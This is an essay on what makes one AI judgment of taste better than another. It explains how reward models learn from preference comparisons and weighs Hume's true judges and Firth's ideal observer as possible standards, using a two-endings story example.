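# What makes one AI judgment of taste better than another

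## What a judgment of taste is, and how a reward model makes one

A judgment of taste is a verdict that something is good, or better than something else, based on how it strikes the judge rather than on a rule or test that settles the matter. People judge stories, songs, buildings and dinners this way, and AI models now do too. Developers train models to predict which of two poems a reader will prefer, or which joke will get more votes, and then use the predictions to train other models to write. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million preference judgments on 2.8 million texts, from jokes and short stories to mathematical proofs, and trained models to predict what voters, editors and gatekeepers had favored.

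A model can predict votes very well without showing whether the voters were right. Anyone who asks whether they were right assumes some standard other than the votes, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Two kinds of taste

Someone who says that pistachio ice cream is better than vanilla is usually reporting what she likes, and if she has tasted both with some attention, there is little left to argue about. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a careful test of a person's favorite flavor, in which the taster cleanses her palate between samples, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and changes the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first spoonful. These steps help her find out what eating each flavor is like for her, but they don't compare her liking with anyone else's.

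Someone who calls one novel better than another will probably suspect that a friend who disagrees has missed something, and may reach for a passage to prove it. In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant distinguished calling something beautiful from calling it agreeable. A man who calls Canary wine agreeable will accept the correction that he ought to say it is agreeable *to him*, but he can't qualify his claim that a poem is beautiful in the same way, because "he demands the same delight from others". Kant kept the phrase "judgment of taste" for claims about beauty. Everyday English and AI research use "taste" for both kinds of claim.

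The two kinds also differ in whether a majority can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), most people can be wrong about beauty, but it makes no sense to say that most human palates are mistaken. People who know a great deal about food know what will please a certain sort of palate.

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume found common sense on both sides of the question of whether a judgment of taste can be wrong. According to one proverb, all sentiment is right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, and looking for the real beauty is as fruitless as looking for the real sweet. But anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as Milton's equal would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Chignell calls this the Ogilby problem in *Ogilby, Milton, Canary Wine, and the Red Scorpion*.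 Hume added that treating all tastes as equal seems acceptable when the two works are nearly equal, and becomes ridiculous only when they are far apart. This matters for AI because two drafts by the same language model are often nearly equal.

Some survey evidence supports the skeptics. Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain reported in 2012 that ordinary people, when asked directly, do not treat their aesthetic judgments as correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people often theorize about their judgments in ways that do not fit their practice, and that professed skeptics go on judging music and household objects like everyone else. That is a fair objection to questionnaires, but it leaves the opposing thesis resting mostly on informal observation of how people argue, which is not much firmer evidence. It seems safe to say that people at least sometimes talk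 as if a verdict on a novel could be mistaken, and seldom talk that way about whether pistachio tastes good.

### From comparisons to scores

Kant also held that no rule could compel anyone to find a dress, a house or a flower beautiful; people want to look for themselves. The lack of such a rule is a practical problem for programmers. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Nobody knows how to write a program that marks these poems the way a program can check an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", so developers collect comparisons and fit a model to them.

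A reward model scores outputs and is trained on preference labels, each of which records one preference. In the standard procedure, a language model produces two outputs for the same request and a person picks one, which makes that output "chosen" and the other "rejected". Labels can also be made without asking anyone to compare the two directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) started from 21,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in answer to the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as the chosen one. The reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then scores both outputs in each pair. Training adjusts the model until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones.

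What links scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

Here A and B are the two outputs, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P(B preferred to A) is the probability that a judge picks B. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives one half, a large positive difference gives nearly 1, and a large negative difference gives nearly 0.

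In *Lecture 2* of a course on the same subject, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. Each item has a positive strength p, and B beats A with probability p(B)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, then dividing top and bottom by e^(r(B)), gives sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)). Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The penalty for each label is −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model scores the chosen output well above the rejected one and large when it does the reverse. Training lowers the average penalty.

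### A thousand readers

Suppose a story about two estranged sisters has two possible endings. Ending A leaves the quarrel unresolved, and ending B is a sentimental one in which the sisters make up in tears. A thousand readers read both, and 700 prefer B.

Write s for the probability that the model assigns to a preference for B. The total penalty over the thousand labels is −700 ln(s) − 300 ln(1 − s), which is lowest when s = 0.7. The score gap that gives this probability is

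r(B) − r(A) = ln(700/300) ≈ 0.85

so the model might score A at 0 and B at 0.85, or A at 5 and B at 5.85.

The calculation doesn't depend on how well the 700 judged. The gap is 0.85 whether they read closely and found the reconciliation earned or half of them skimmed to the last paragraph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the score as standing for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, the score can reflect tone, length, format and taste, but also the rater's culture and the layout of the screen where the rater made the choice.

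Kant allowed that a host who knows how to please every guest has taste, but only in a comparative sense. The host's rules are generalizations about what people enjoy, so the host has no grounds to demand that a guest who dislikes the dinner like it. A reward model that has learned from the thousand readers has taste in the same comparative sense.

### Judges that give reasons

The model in the example is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. Such models are efficient and stable, as *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward-model design, notes, but a bare number is hard to interpret. A generative reward model writes out reasons before its verdict. The one in *UniCreative* (2026), a method for training creative-writing models, draws up criteria to suit each request and then compares two drafts. The reasons make the verdict easier to inspect, but every word of them takes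 more computing time. (Raychev and colleagues also use "generative reward model" for models that output only the letter A or B.) Developers can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose language model to act as an impartial judge and answer A, B or tie. This is common and easy to set up, although Lambert reports that such judges tend to score below trained reward models on tests of reward modeling.

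A judge that gives reasons may still only be reproducing majority preference, depending on how it was trained. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by rewarding only verdicts that matched the label, so the quality of the reasons was not itself rewarded. A language model that has not been trained as a judge has no such labels to match, but its standard of judgment then depends on its earlier training and the wording of the instruction, and may be hard to identify.

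### What the scores do to other models

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for the scores: selecting training data, training a model directly, and choosing among finished outputs. Choosing among outputs is the simplest. A writing model produces, say, twenty endings, and the reward model picks the one to show. In rejection sampling, developers instead train the writing model to imitate the top-scoring endings. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the writing model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from how it wrote before. Raychev and colleagues used a related method in which the judge chose between two new stories by the model in training, and each round made the model more likely to write stories like the winner.

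These methods can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Suppose the writing model starts out equally likely to write ending A or ending B, and developers train it by reinforcement learning on a reward that is 0.85 higher for B. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of B over A become (7/3)^(1/β), where β is the weight on the drift penalty. With β at 1, the model writes B seven times in ten, matching the readers' vote. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never leaves the quarrel open, although three readers in ten wanted it to. Whether the 700 readers who chose B judged well therefore matters more than it did when they were choosing only for themselves.

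### Four candidate standards

To be better, a verdict on the two endings would have to come closer to some standard, and the possible standards differ in two respects. The first is whose judgment counts. It may be that of actual people, or of people who have been made better informed, less biased and more widely read. Philosophers call such improvement idealization. The second is whether the verdict holds for everyone or only for the person concerned.

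| | One standard for everyone | One standard per person |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual judges** | The votes of actual people | One user's actual liking |
| **Idealized judges** | The verdict of true judges or an ideal observer | The advice of an ideal advisor |

B is the better ending if the majority vote is the standard. If the standard is what each reader likes, B is better for 700 readers and A is better for the other 300, so a model picking an ending for one of those 300 should pick A.

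Hume used the term "true judges" for critics with the traits that qualify a person to set the standard. An ideal observer is an imagined judge, informed and impartial, whose reaction determines what is good for everyone. Either might favor A. If so, the 700 are mistaken, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

An ideal advisor is an improved version of a particular reader, and what the advisor would want for the actual reader determines what is good for that reader. Sobel imagines that he has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though it would delight him. His lack of desire hardly shows that pineapple would do him no good. Similarly, a reader who voted for B after a lifetime of reading stories with tidy endings might want A for herself if she read more widely. Her neighbor might read just as widely and still want B, and by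 this standard neither of them has made an error.

The personal standards suit ice cream, while the verdict of true judges or an ideal observer suits novels, where people demand agreement from one another. Voting gives one answer for everybody, as a claim about a novel is meant to, but it does so by adding up personal likings, which make no claim on anyone else. The reward model in the example uses voting as its standard.

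Any of these verdicts can either track value or constitute it. Suppose we ask the thousand readers which ending is longer, and 700 say B. They could all be wrong, because someone can count the words. If they are right, their verdict *tracks* a fact that was there before they answered. Now suppose we ask which ending they like more, and 700 sincerely say B. Then B is the readers' favorite, and no later discovery about the text could show otherwise, because their preferences *constitute* its being the favorite. "Which ending is better?" could be either kind of question. Subjectivists about well-being, as Sobel describes them, hold that the right sort of desire makes a thing good for the person who has it. Value realists, as Kirwin describes them in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, think people discover value in the world and do not produce it by their attitudes. Kirwin observes that most realists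 still make exceptions, and quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that many of the things people pursue acquire value only through their interest in them. Pistachio ice cream is a plausible exception. The ending of a story is harder to classify, and the classification matters when training a model. If the readers' verdicts only track how good an ending is, a second reading or a better critic could show that a perfectly fitted reward model is wrong about ending B. If the verdicts constitute how good it is, the model can be wrong only by misrepresenting them.

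## Hume's true judges: which critics qualify

Hume published *Of the Standard of Taste* in 1757, partly to fill out a book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays, on suicide and the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him the remaining volume was too slim to bind.

Hume accepted two common-sense views about taste: no feeling about a poem is false, yet it is absurd to rank Ogilby as Milton's equal. He therefore needed to explain how a feeling could be defective without being false.

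Hume compared taste to the senses, which illness can distort. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a man with jaundice doesn't trust his eyes about color. We call the color that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one, even if we think color exists only in the mind. Hume thought that taste has a healthy state too, and that certain qualities in a work naturally please people who are in it. His evidence was that Homer had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London. When someone didn't enjoy such a work, Hume looked for the fault in the person.

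### The key in the wine

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show what such a fault is like. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a highly regarded barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it, but tastes iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key tied to a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen noticed something real, but not that it made the wine worse. As Sverdlik points out in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality* (1986), the people who laughed could admit that the wine tasted of leather and call that an improvement. Hume compares finding the key to producing a general rule about what pleases. In Sverdlik's reconstruction, A and B disagree about a wine. A gets B to agree that a metallic taste spoils wine, using other bottles that B dislikes for that reason. A then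 gets B to notice the metal in this wine, and B concedes that he missed it. The same procedure could work on a story if a reader who thinks coincidences ruined three other plots has overlooked one in this plot.

The argument stops working if B changes his mind about the rule. Hume can't make him accept it again, because Hume thinks the rules only summarize what people have enjoyed. He says that if a supposed fault turns out to please, it isn't a fault.

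### Five traits

People miss things in a work for several reasons, and Hume lists five traits a critic needs to avoid these errors. The table adds an example of each error, using the story of the two estranged sisters, where ending A leaves the quarrel unresolved and ending B has a tearful reconciliation.

| Trait | What goes wrong without it | A reader of the two endings who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
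| Delicacy | The critic notices only the most obvious qualities | Notices the tears and misses the one line that makes them believable |
| Practice | The verdict is hesitant and confused, and showy work pleases too much at first | Loves ending B on a single hurried reading and would tire of it on a second |
| Comparison | The critic admires trivial merits | Has never read a better reconciliation scene |
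| Freedom from prejudice | Feelings about the author, or the habits of the critic's own time and place, distort the response | Prefers whichever ending a friend wrote |
| Good sense | The critic can't see how the parts fit together or serve the work's purpose | Doesn't notice that ending B never settles what the quarrel was about |

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, observes that of Hume's five traits of a true judge, only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison improve taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are useful in any inquiry. Freedom from prejudice requires more than neutrality. An orator speaks to a particular crowd, so a foreign critic who reads the speech centuries later has to imagine being in that crowd before judging it.

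Hume thought critics with all five traits were rare even in the most cultivated periods. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics, "wherever they are to be found".

### Breaking the circle

Anyone who wants to use this standard has to find the true judges. Choosing them by whether they admire the best books is circular, because the standard defines the best books as the ones true judges admire. Discussions of this objection usually start with Peter Kivy's *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967). Kivy thought that three of the five traits avoid it.

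We can find out whether a critic lacks good sense or is prejudiced, for example by reasoning badly or favoring her friends, without first settling which novels are good. Windsor and Kivy agree about this, but Kivy thought we need to know which works are good to judge a critic's practice and comparison. Windsor replies that a critic only needs experience of many works of many kinds, including bad ones, since she also has to learn how much blame a bad work deserves.

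That leaves delicacy. Kivy suggested that emotionally sensitive people are likely to have it, so we could look for emotional sensitivity instead. But Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for such sensitivity, which would be odd advice if people usually had both.

Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. Some works have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, and we can identify them without asking a true judge. We can draw rules from these works about what counts as a beauty or a blemish, then use the rules to see who notices more. Suppose two visitors are looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, and only one sees that a disciple's receding hand is much too large. If both agree that bad proportion is a fault in a painting of that type, the visitor who noticed it has given some evidence of her delicacy. If she keeps noticing more than her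 companion over a day, he should probably defer to her.

This removes the logical circle, but in practice the test of time is less independent of critics. Caravaggio was out of favor from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit his return to a critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the applause so long as it becomes general and lasts. But publishers, teachers and museums decide which old works people get to see, and they listen to critics, so a work's long survival is partly evidence of which critics had influence. The test is also slow, so nobody can apply it to a story that a model wrote this morning except through the rules, and Hume states very few of those.

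Another question is why these five traits make a good critic. Hume says everyone agrees that they do. Windsor doubts this, because some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg refused to spend time with a painting before reaching a verdict. Windsor would therefore allow separate "worlds" of taste, each with its own qualified critics. This is more plausible than Hume's view, but it gives up a single standard for everyone and doesn't yet explain why an outsider should care what the qualified critics like.

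### When qualified critics disagree

Malcolm Budd saw no reason why two true judges, each with all five of Hume's traits, should feel the same about a work, and he accused Hume of "blithe optimism". Shelley (2013), in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges*, replies that true judges never disagree, by Hume's definition of them, and that the test of time shows they agree often enough to supply a standard.

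The first part of the reply is hard to use. A blog post on the exchange, *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), mostly supports Shelley but describes a hypothetical film critic, an excellent one, who has seen *Citizen Kane* several times and thinks it is overblown kitsch. If we conclude that her taste is faulty only because she disagrees, we guarantee agreement among true judges by excluding anyone who dissents, and their agreement is no longer evidence about the film. The second part is better, but it works best for cases like Homer, where hardly anyone needed a standard.

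Shelley's earlier paper, *Hume's Double Standard of Taste* (1994), describes the underlying dilemma. If true judges are real people, they make mistakes and often disagree. Ideal judges may do neither, but nobody can ask them which ending is better. Scholars still disagree about which kind Hume meant.

Sverdlik doubts that asking better-qualified people would even bring us closer to the ideal verdict. Opinions need not approach the ideal steadily as qualifications improve. Someone who admires Tchaikovsky, for example, may come to despise him after learning a little more about classical music. A critic with more practice than we have may also have a blind spot for the work in dispute.

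Hume allowed that in some disagreements nobody is at fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like brevity and others like ornament. Readers are also less moved by unfamiliar customs, such as princesses fetching water from the spring. Hume thought no standard could decide between such preferences, although a critic would be wrong to condemn every style except her favorite. He made no such allowance for morals, and thought it a real defect in a poem if the poet describes cruelty without any sign of disapproval.

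According to Shelley's 1994 paper, the verdict has to be joint because of these blameless differences. One true judge may prefer ending B because of a tender disposition, but that explanation becomes less likely if a hundred prefer it. To rule it out completely, we would need every true judge to agree, including dead, unborn and merely possible ones, because a single qualified dissenter would show that the difference is blameless.

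The two endings could easily be such a case, with ending B suiting warm-hearted true judges and ending A reflective ones. Hume's standard would then rank neither above the other. A reward model that gives each ending one score can at best score them equally, as it would two endings that every reader found equally good. Someone choosing an ending for a particular reader would want to know whether the endings suit different readers or are equally good for everyone.

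### Do the raters qualify?

A developer who wanted a reward model to meet Hume's standard would presumably collect labels from true judges. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, suggests that training on human feedback already does something similar, and describes it as "industrializing Hume's standard" because it combines the preferences of thousands of raters. Karim says each rater is presumably an expert in the domain, and the comparison to Hume's standard depends heavily on that assumption.

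Karim's own experiment used ordinary raters, 117 American adults recruited online who had used an AI system before. They read answers by four unnamed models to three requests: to explain opportunity cost to a beginner, to draft an email asking a manager for a meeting, and to help choose between two trips. They rated each answer for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. A single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation in these ratings, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Among participants who had to pick the most beautiful model, conciseness best predicted their choice.

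The raters barely distinguished good prose from clear prose, but this doesn't show that they lacked delicacy. An email to a manager has few beauties apart from clarity, and Karim had no panel of experienced critics rate the same texts. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the raters had Hume's traits, since Karim selected them for having used AI, which has little to do with practice in reading or judging prose.

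Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but keeps the ones that most raters share, and Hume thought that most people had at least one of the five defects. If half of the 700 readers who chose ending B skimmed to the last paragraph, recruiting ten thousand more readers with the same habit would only measure the same preference more precisely. A training set that counts every rater equally is closer to a poll than to Hume's joint verdict, which is an agreement among people who qualify. Researchers have to measure how much the two differ for a given kind of writing.

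### Do the models?

A model might have the traits of Hume's true judge even if its raters don't. Practice looks like its strongest trait, since its training text can include more novels and reviews than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Hume valued practice because it sharpens a person's response, and he wanted critics to return to the work they were judging. A language model's reading mostly trained it to predict the next word, and it is an open question whether this also sharpens its verdicts on stories. A developer could start by having the model choose between two endings, then having it read them again in the opposite order to check whether its choice changes.

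How well a model compares works depends on what it learned to compare. A general language model has been trained on both Homer and a great deal of bad fan fiction. A reward model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, like the one Raychev and colleagues built, also starts from a broadly trained language model, but its labels only record which story in each pair got more votes. Hume thought that a peasant would admire the coarsest painting because he had seen nothing better. A reward model whose labels all came from weak stories could likewise give its highest scores to stories that are only better than other weak ones.

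The story of the wine suggests a test for delicacy. An experimenter could take a good unpublished poem, spoil the rhythm of one line, and see whether the model lowers its score and can point to the line. A famous poem wouldn't work because the model might have memorized the original. Both results matter because a model could find the damaged line and still not count it as a fault.

A model can pick up people's prejudices from its training, even though it has no friends or rivals among authors. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) cites earlier research that asked models to rate images given demographic details and found stereotypes in the results. For stories, a simple check would be to submit the same text under different authors' names. Hume would also call a model prejudiced if it judged a bedtime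 story by what adult reviewers admire, because it would not have taken the intended audience's point of view.

Good sense is probably the easiest trait to grant AI models, since they now equal or surpass people at many kinds of reasoning. Hume thought that a sensible man with experience of an art could almost always judge its beauty. But he was writing about people, and he assumed they would feel something when they read.

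### Feeling a verdict and predicting one

For Hume, a critic judges a poem beautiful by reading it and feeling pleasure, rather than by inferring its beauty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful one is no reason to think it equally beautiful; somebody has to read it. The critic's verdict requires both this pleasure and a suitable point of view. If a model feels nothing, it might predict what true judges will say without being one of them, much as an instrument could detect the iron in the wine without disliking it.

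Some interpreters take Hume to mean that a beautiful thing is one that *would* please suitable people in suitable conditions, just as a brittle vase is one that would break if dropped. On this reading, a model could know that a poem is beautiful without enjoying it, as we can know that a vase is brittle without breaking it. The encyclopedia entry argues that this was probably not Hume's view, since he denied that verdicts of taste are true or false and that anyone could infer beauty before feeling it.

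Nobody has settled whether current models feel anything. In May 2026, Abe and colleagues compared what people and models report when they judge beauty. In the human data, 511 Japanese-speaking participants each looked at 18 photographs from a set of 347. They rated each photograph's beauty on a nine-point scale, chose their three strongest emotions from a list of 32, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models gave numbers for seven parts of the body instead of clicking on a picture.

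The models predicted the average beauty rating well. Their average scores rose almost one for one with the human averages (a slope of 0.97), but were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher. They also came closer to the human average than a typical participant did, though this is not very surprising, because individual tastes vary a lot. Joy and satisfaction were linked to beauty, and disgust to a lack of it, in largely the same way for people and models. But awe was strongly linked to beauty for the models and not significantly linked to it for the participants. The researchers suggest that the models may reflect the literature on aesthetics, which often connects the two.

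People and models differed much more in their reports about the body. Among people, higher beauty ratings went with reports of stronger sensations in the upper abdomen. The models generally showed no such link, and their higher beauty ratings tended to go with reports of weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Abe and colleagues think text may contain too little usable information about interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, for a model to learn these patterns.

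This is roughly what we would expect of a system that had learned which photographs people call beautiful without sharing their response, but it is weak evidence that the models felt nothing. Clicking on a body and writing down numbers are different tasks. Developers may also have trained the models to answer this way. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, favored responses that didn't imply having a body or feelings, and a model trained on such a principle would tend to deny having feelings whether or not it had any. The models were also old by the time the study appeared. And because the participants were not true judges, the close match in scores shows only that models can predict the average taste of ordinary people.

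A model's prediction of critics' verdicts should not be counted as another verdict. If nine critics admire a novel, and a model trained on their reviews predicts that they will, the novel still has nine verdicts in its favor. An accurate model could choose endings for millions of readers as those critics would have. But when a writer tries something no critic has responded to, the model has to extrapolate from responses to older work, and on Hume's view somebody has to read the new work and see whether it pleases.

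## The ideal observer: one informed and impartial standard for everyone

Whoever Hume's true judges were, the American philosopher Roderick Firth based his standard for ethics on an openly imaginary judge, one who couldn't make the usual mistakes. Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, analyzed moral claims as claims about how such a judge would react. In general form:

"x is good" means "any ideal observer would have reaction R to x in conditions C"

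R might be a feeling of approval, and a claim that something is wrong would have a different R. These claims are hypothetical, so they can be true even if no such observer exists.

Firth wanted the analysis to be "absolutist", meaning that it should contain no word like "I", whose meaning changes with the speaker (Campbell, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, 2018). If "ending A is better" meant "I prefer ending A", a reader who said it wouldn't contradict a reader who said B was better, since each would be describing her own preference. On Firth's analysis, the two readers make incompatible claims about the same imagined observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground.

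### Six characteristics

*Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu* (Jaśtal, 2007), a Polish account of the debate, describes Firth's method. We start with the characteristics we expect of someone who thinks carefully about a moral question, and then we perfect them. Firth identified six such characteristics. He was writing about ethics, so the last column of the table extrapolates them to the story of the two estranged sisters.

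| Characteristic | What it means | What it would rule out in a judge of the two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Knows everything except what is right or good | Missing a clue to why the sisters quarreled |
| Omnipercipient | Imagines all the facts as vividly as if perceiving them | Knowing that the sisters cry without picturing it |
| Disinterested | Wants nothing merely because it involves a particular person | Favoring the ending that a brother wrote |
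| Dispassionate | Has no emotions, such as jealousy, toward particular individuals as such | Disliking an ending out of envy of its author |
| Consistent | Always reacts to the same thing in the same way | Preferring A on Monday and B on Tuesday |
| Otherwise normal | Has ordinary human psychology in other respects | Preferring whichever ending has more commas |

Firth's observer is disinterested, meaning that it has no desires that depend on properties that can't be defined without referring to a particular person. A judge who wants a story to win a prize more because she believes her brother wrote it is not disinterested, since being written by her brother is such a property. Firth considered adding love and compassion to the observer's traits but left them out. He thought they were useful to a judge mainly because of the knowledge and disinterestedness closely related to them, which the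 observer already had.

The observer's knowledge can't include moral facts, or the definition becomes circular. If the observer approves of good acts because it knows they are good, we can't then explain "good" as what the observer approves of. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, says the theory has to be more informative than that. For taste, we would probably have to exclude more than facts about what is good, since calling a line of dialogue clumsy is already a judgment. The observer could know every word of the line and how it sounds, but would have to react to it before anyone could call it clumsy.

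Requiring the observer to know everything may seem excessive, since a judge only needs the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, Firth's main critic in the 1950s, proposed limiting the observer to facts that could change its reaction. Firth replied that identifying those facts would require a second observer who knows everything.

Firth used the ideal observer to analyze what moral words mean, which is bold, since most people who call something good have never thought about an omniscient being. Brandt used it mainly as a standard of correctness, according to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. A reader can then mean whatever she likes by "better", and her verdict is correct if a suitably qualified judge would share it. This standard is enough for evaluating a reward model, because the question there is whether its choices are right.

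### From moral judgment to taste

Jason Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), applies a single ideal observer theory to ethics, knowledge and aesthetics. Kawall defines a semi-ideal observer as anyone who has the traits that psychologically healthy people consider ideal. The ideal observer then has the traits that semi-ideal observers consider ideal. For judges of stories, traits chosen this way might well include a sense of humor, which Firth's list doesn't mention.

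Firth's own list fits taste less well. An omniscient reader knows who the murderer is before opening a detective story. Brandt pointed out that an omniscient observer could never feel surprise, disappointment or anxiety, so its emotional life would be quite unlike a human's. He was worried about moral reactions, but the problem looks worse for detective stories, which authors write largely to produce such feelings.

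Perhaps an omnipercipient observer could vividly imagine a first-time reader's surprise. But then the observer would only be reporting that reader's reaction, and we would still have to choose the reader, since a sharp one may guess the murderer by chapter three. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, argues that even a perfect description of a work isn't enough to gauge its experiential value, and sometimes spoils the work. We could hide the plot from the observer, but somebody would have to decide which facts to hide, and Firth's reply to Brandt would apply again.

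Firth's ideal observer is dispassionate only in the narrow sense that it has no emotions toward an individual as that individual. It can still pity Lear, because anyone who pities an old man shut out in a storm by his daughters could pity another man in his place. It can't hate Goneril for resembling an ex-wife, but little seems lost by excluding that response.

Disinterestedness may have a bigger drawback. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, argues that trying to develop a sensibility that gives us access to as much aesthetic value as possible threatens our attachments to particular poems, paintings and songs. Riggle is asking how to live, but Firth's observer would lack such attachments too. It couldn't treasure a song for having been played at a particular woman's wedding. A defender of Firth's standard could say that the attachment shows what the song is worth to one person, not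 how good it is. That seems right, and it means that a single standard for everyone leaves out some of what people want from art.

Consistency causes trouble with jokes, which are usually funnier the first time. Jaśtal worries that omnipercipience causes trouble too, because an observer who identified completely with everyone involved might lose the emotional independence to react at all. An observer who felt the delight of the 700 readers who chose ending B as vividly as the irritation of the 300 who chose A would still need a preference of its own. That preference would presumably come from the normal human psychology that Firth left in place.

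### Would ideal observers agree?

Like Hume's true judges, two observers with all of Firth's characteristics might differ in temperament and prefer different endings. His analysis would then have the awkward result that "A is better" and "B is better" are both false, because each claim requires that any ideal observer would have the same preference.

Jaśtal takes an example from the Polish philosopher W. Galewicz. Human beings fear suffering and death, so an otherwise normal observer must fear them too, but it is hard to say how much without making a moral judgment. The two endings raise a similar question about how much sadness an ideal reader should be able to bear.

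Firth thought that observers with the same complete knowledge, vivid imagination and impartiality would come to share every other trait that mattered. Brandt doubted it, citing psychological and anthropological research suggesting that people from different cultures can agree on the facts, have no stake in the matter and still react differently. Firth answered that no such research could rule out the possibility that these differences were fully explained by ignorance, self-interest or failure to understand others. Jaśtal thinks neither side can win, because nobody can test the theory, and anyone who imagines the observer's reaction is extrapolating from their own. For taste, Brandt's side looks stronger, because critics who have studied the same novels for decades still disagree about them, and Firth could give the same answer however long they kept disagreeing.

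Thomas Carson accepted that ideal observers might disagree. He concluded that if they would agree about some moral questions and not others, only the questions they agree about have objectively correct answers. Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect disagreement. Carson's view seems to suit taste better. It is hard to imagine an informed and impartial observer ranking Ogilby above Milton, so Milton can be the better poet, though there may be no fact about which ending is better.

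### Knowing how the observer would react

Even where ideal observers would agree, we need a way to find out what they would say. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord sets out a worry he attributes to Hume, arguing that we have neither the knowledge nor the psychological equipment to anticipate an ideal observer's reactions. People who disagree about someone's character will also disagree about what the observer would think of it. Linda Zagzebski adds that anyone can try to be impartial, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then respond.

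Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, and can do that without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Our predictions need to be reliable, but we don't need to be certain of them. Nobody has given us a reason to think that the observer's opinion of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it conceivably could. We can also learn from admirable people, such as Kawall's example of Dorothy Day, who cofounded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Anyone who thinks that more information would have made her stop caring about poverty needs to explain why.

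Kawall also points out that the ideal observer is a standard, not a method for making decisions. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child can do the right thing without wondering what an ideal observer would think. People who do have time to deliberate can ask friends to point out their biases, and an ideal observer theorist has no reason to discourage this.

These replies are meant to work for aesthetics too, with suitable changes, but they are less convincing there. A zoologist can check a prediction about a bat by watching the bat, but we can check predictions about an ideal observer only against verdicts we already trust. Ethics has more of those than taste does. Almost everyone is sure the observer would condemn torture, but few verdicts on stories are that secure, apart from lopsided comparisons like the one between Milton and Ogilby.

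Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, gives another reason for doubt. Refining our taste also changes our aesthetic character, and our life history affects how we appreciate art. Kieran concludes that we are unlikely to know reliably how even our own ideal counterpart would respond to a particular work. An omniscient observer who is not a version of ourselves is unlikely to be easier to predict.

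### A more human observer

Firth wrote that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe thinks this separates the observer from human sensibilities, leaving it unclear why its decisions should bind or motivate us. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) similarly argues against a dispassionate observer, because only a passionate being's reaction would motivate people and keep ethical decisions within human grasp.

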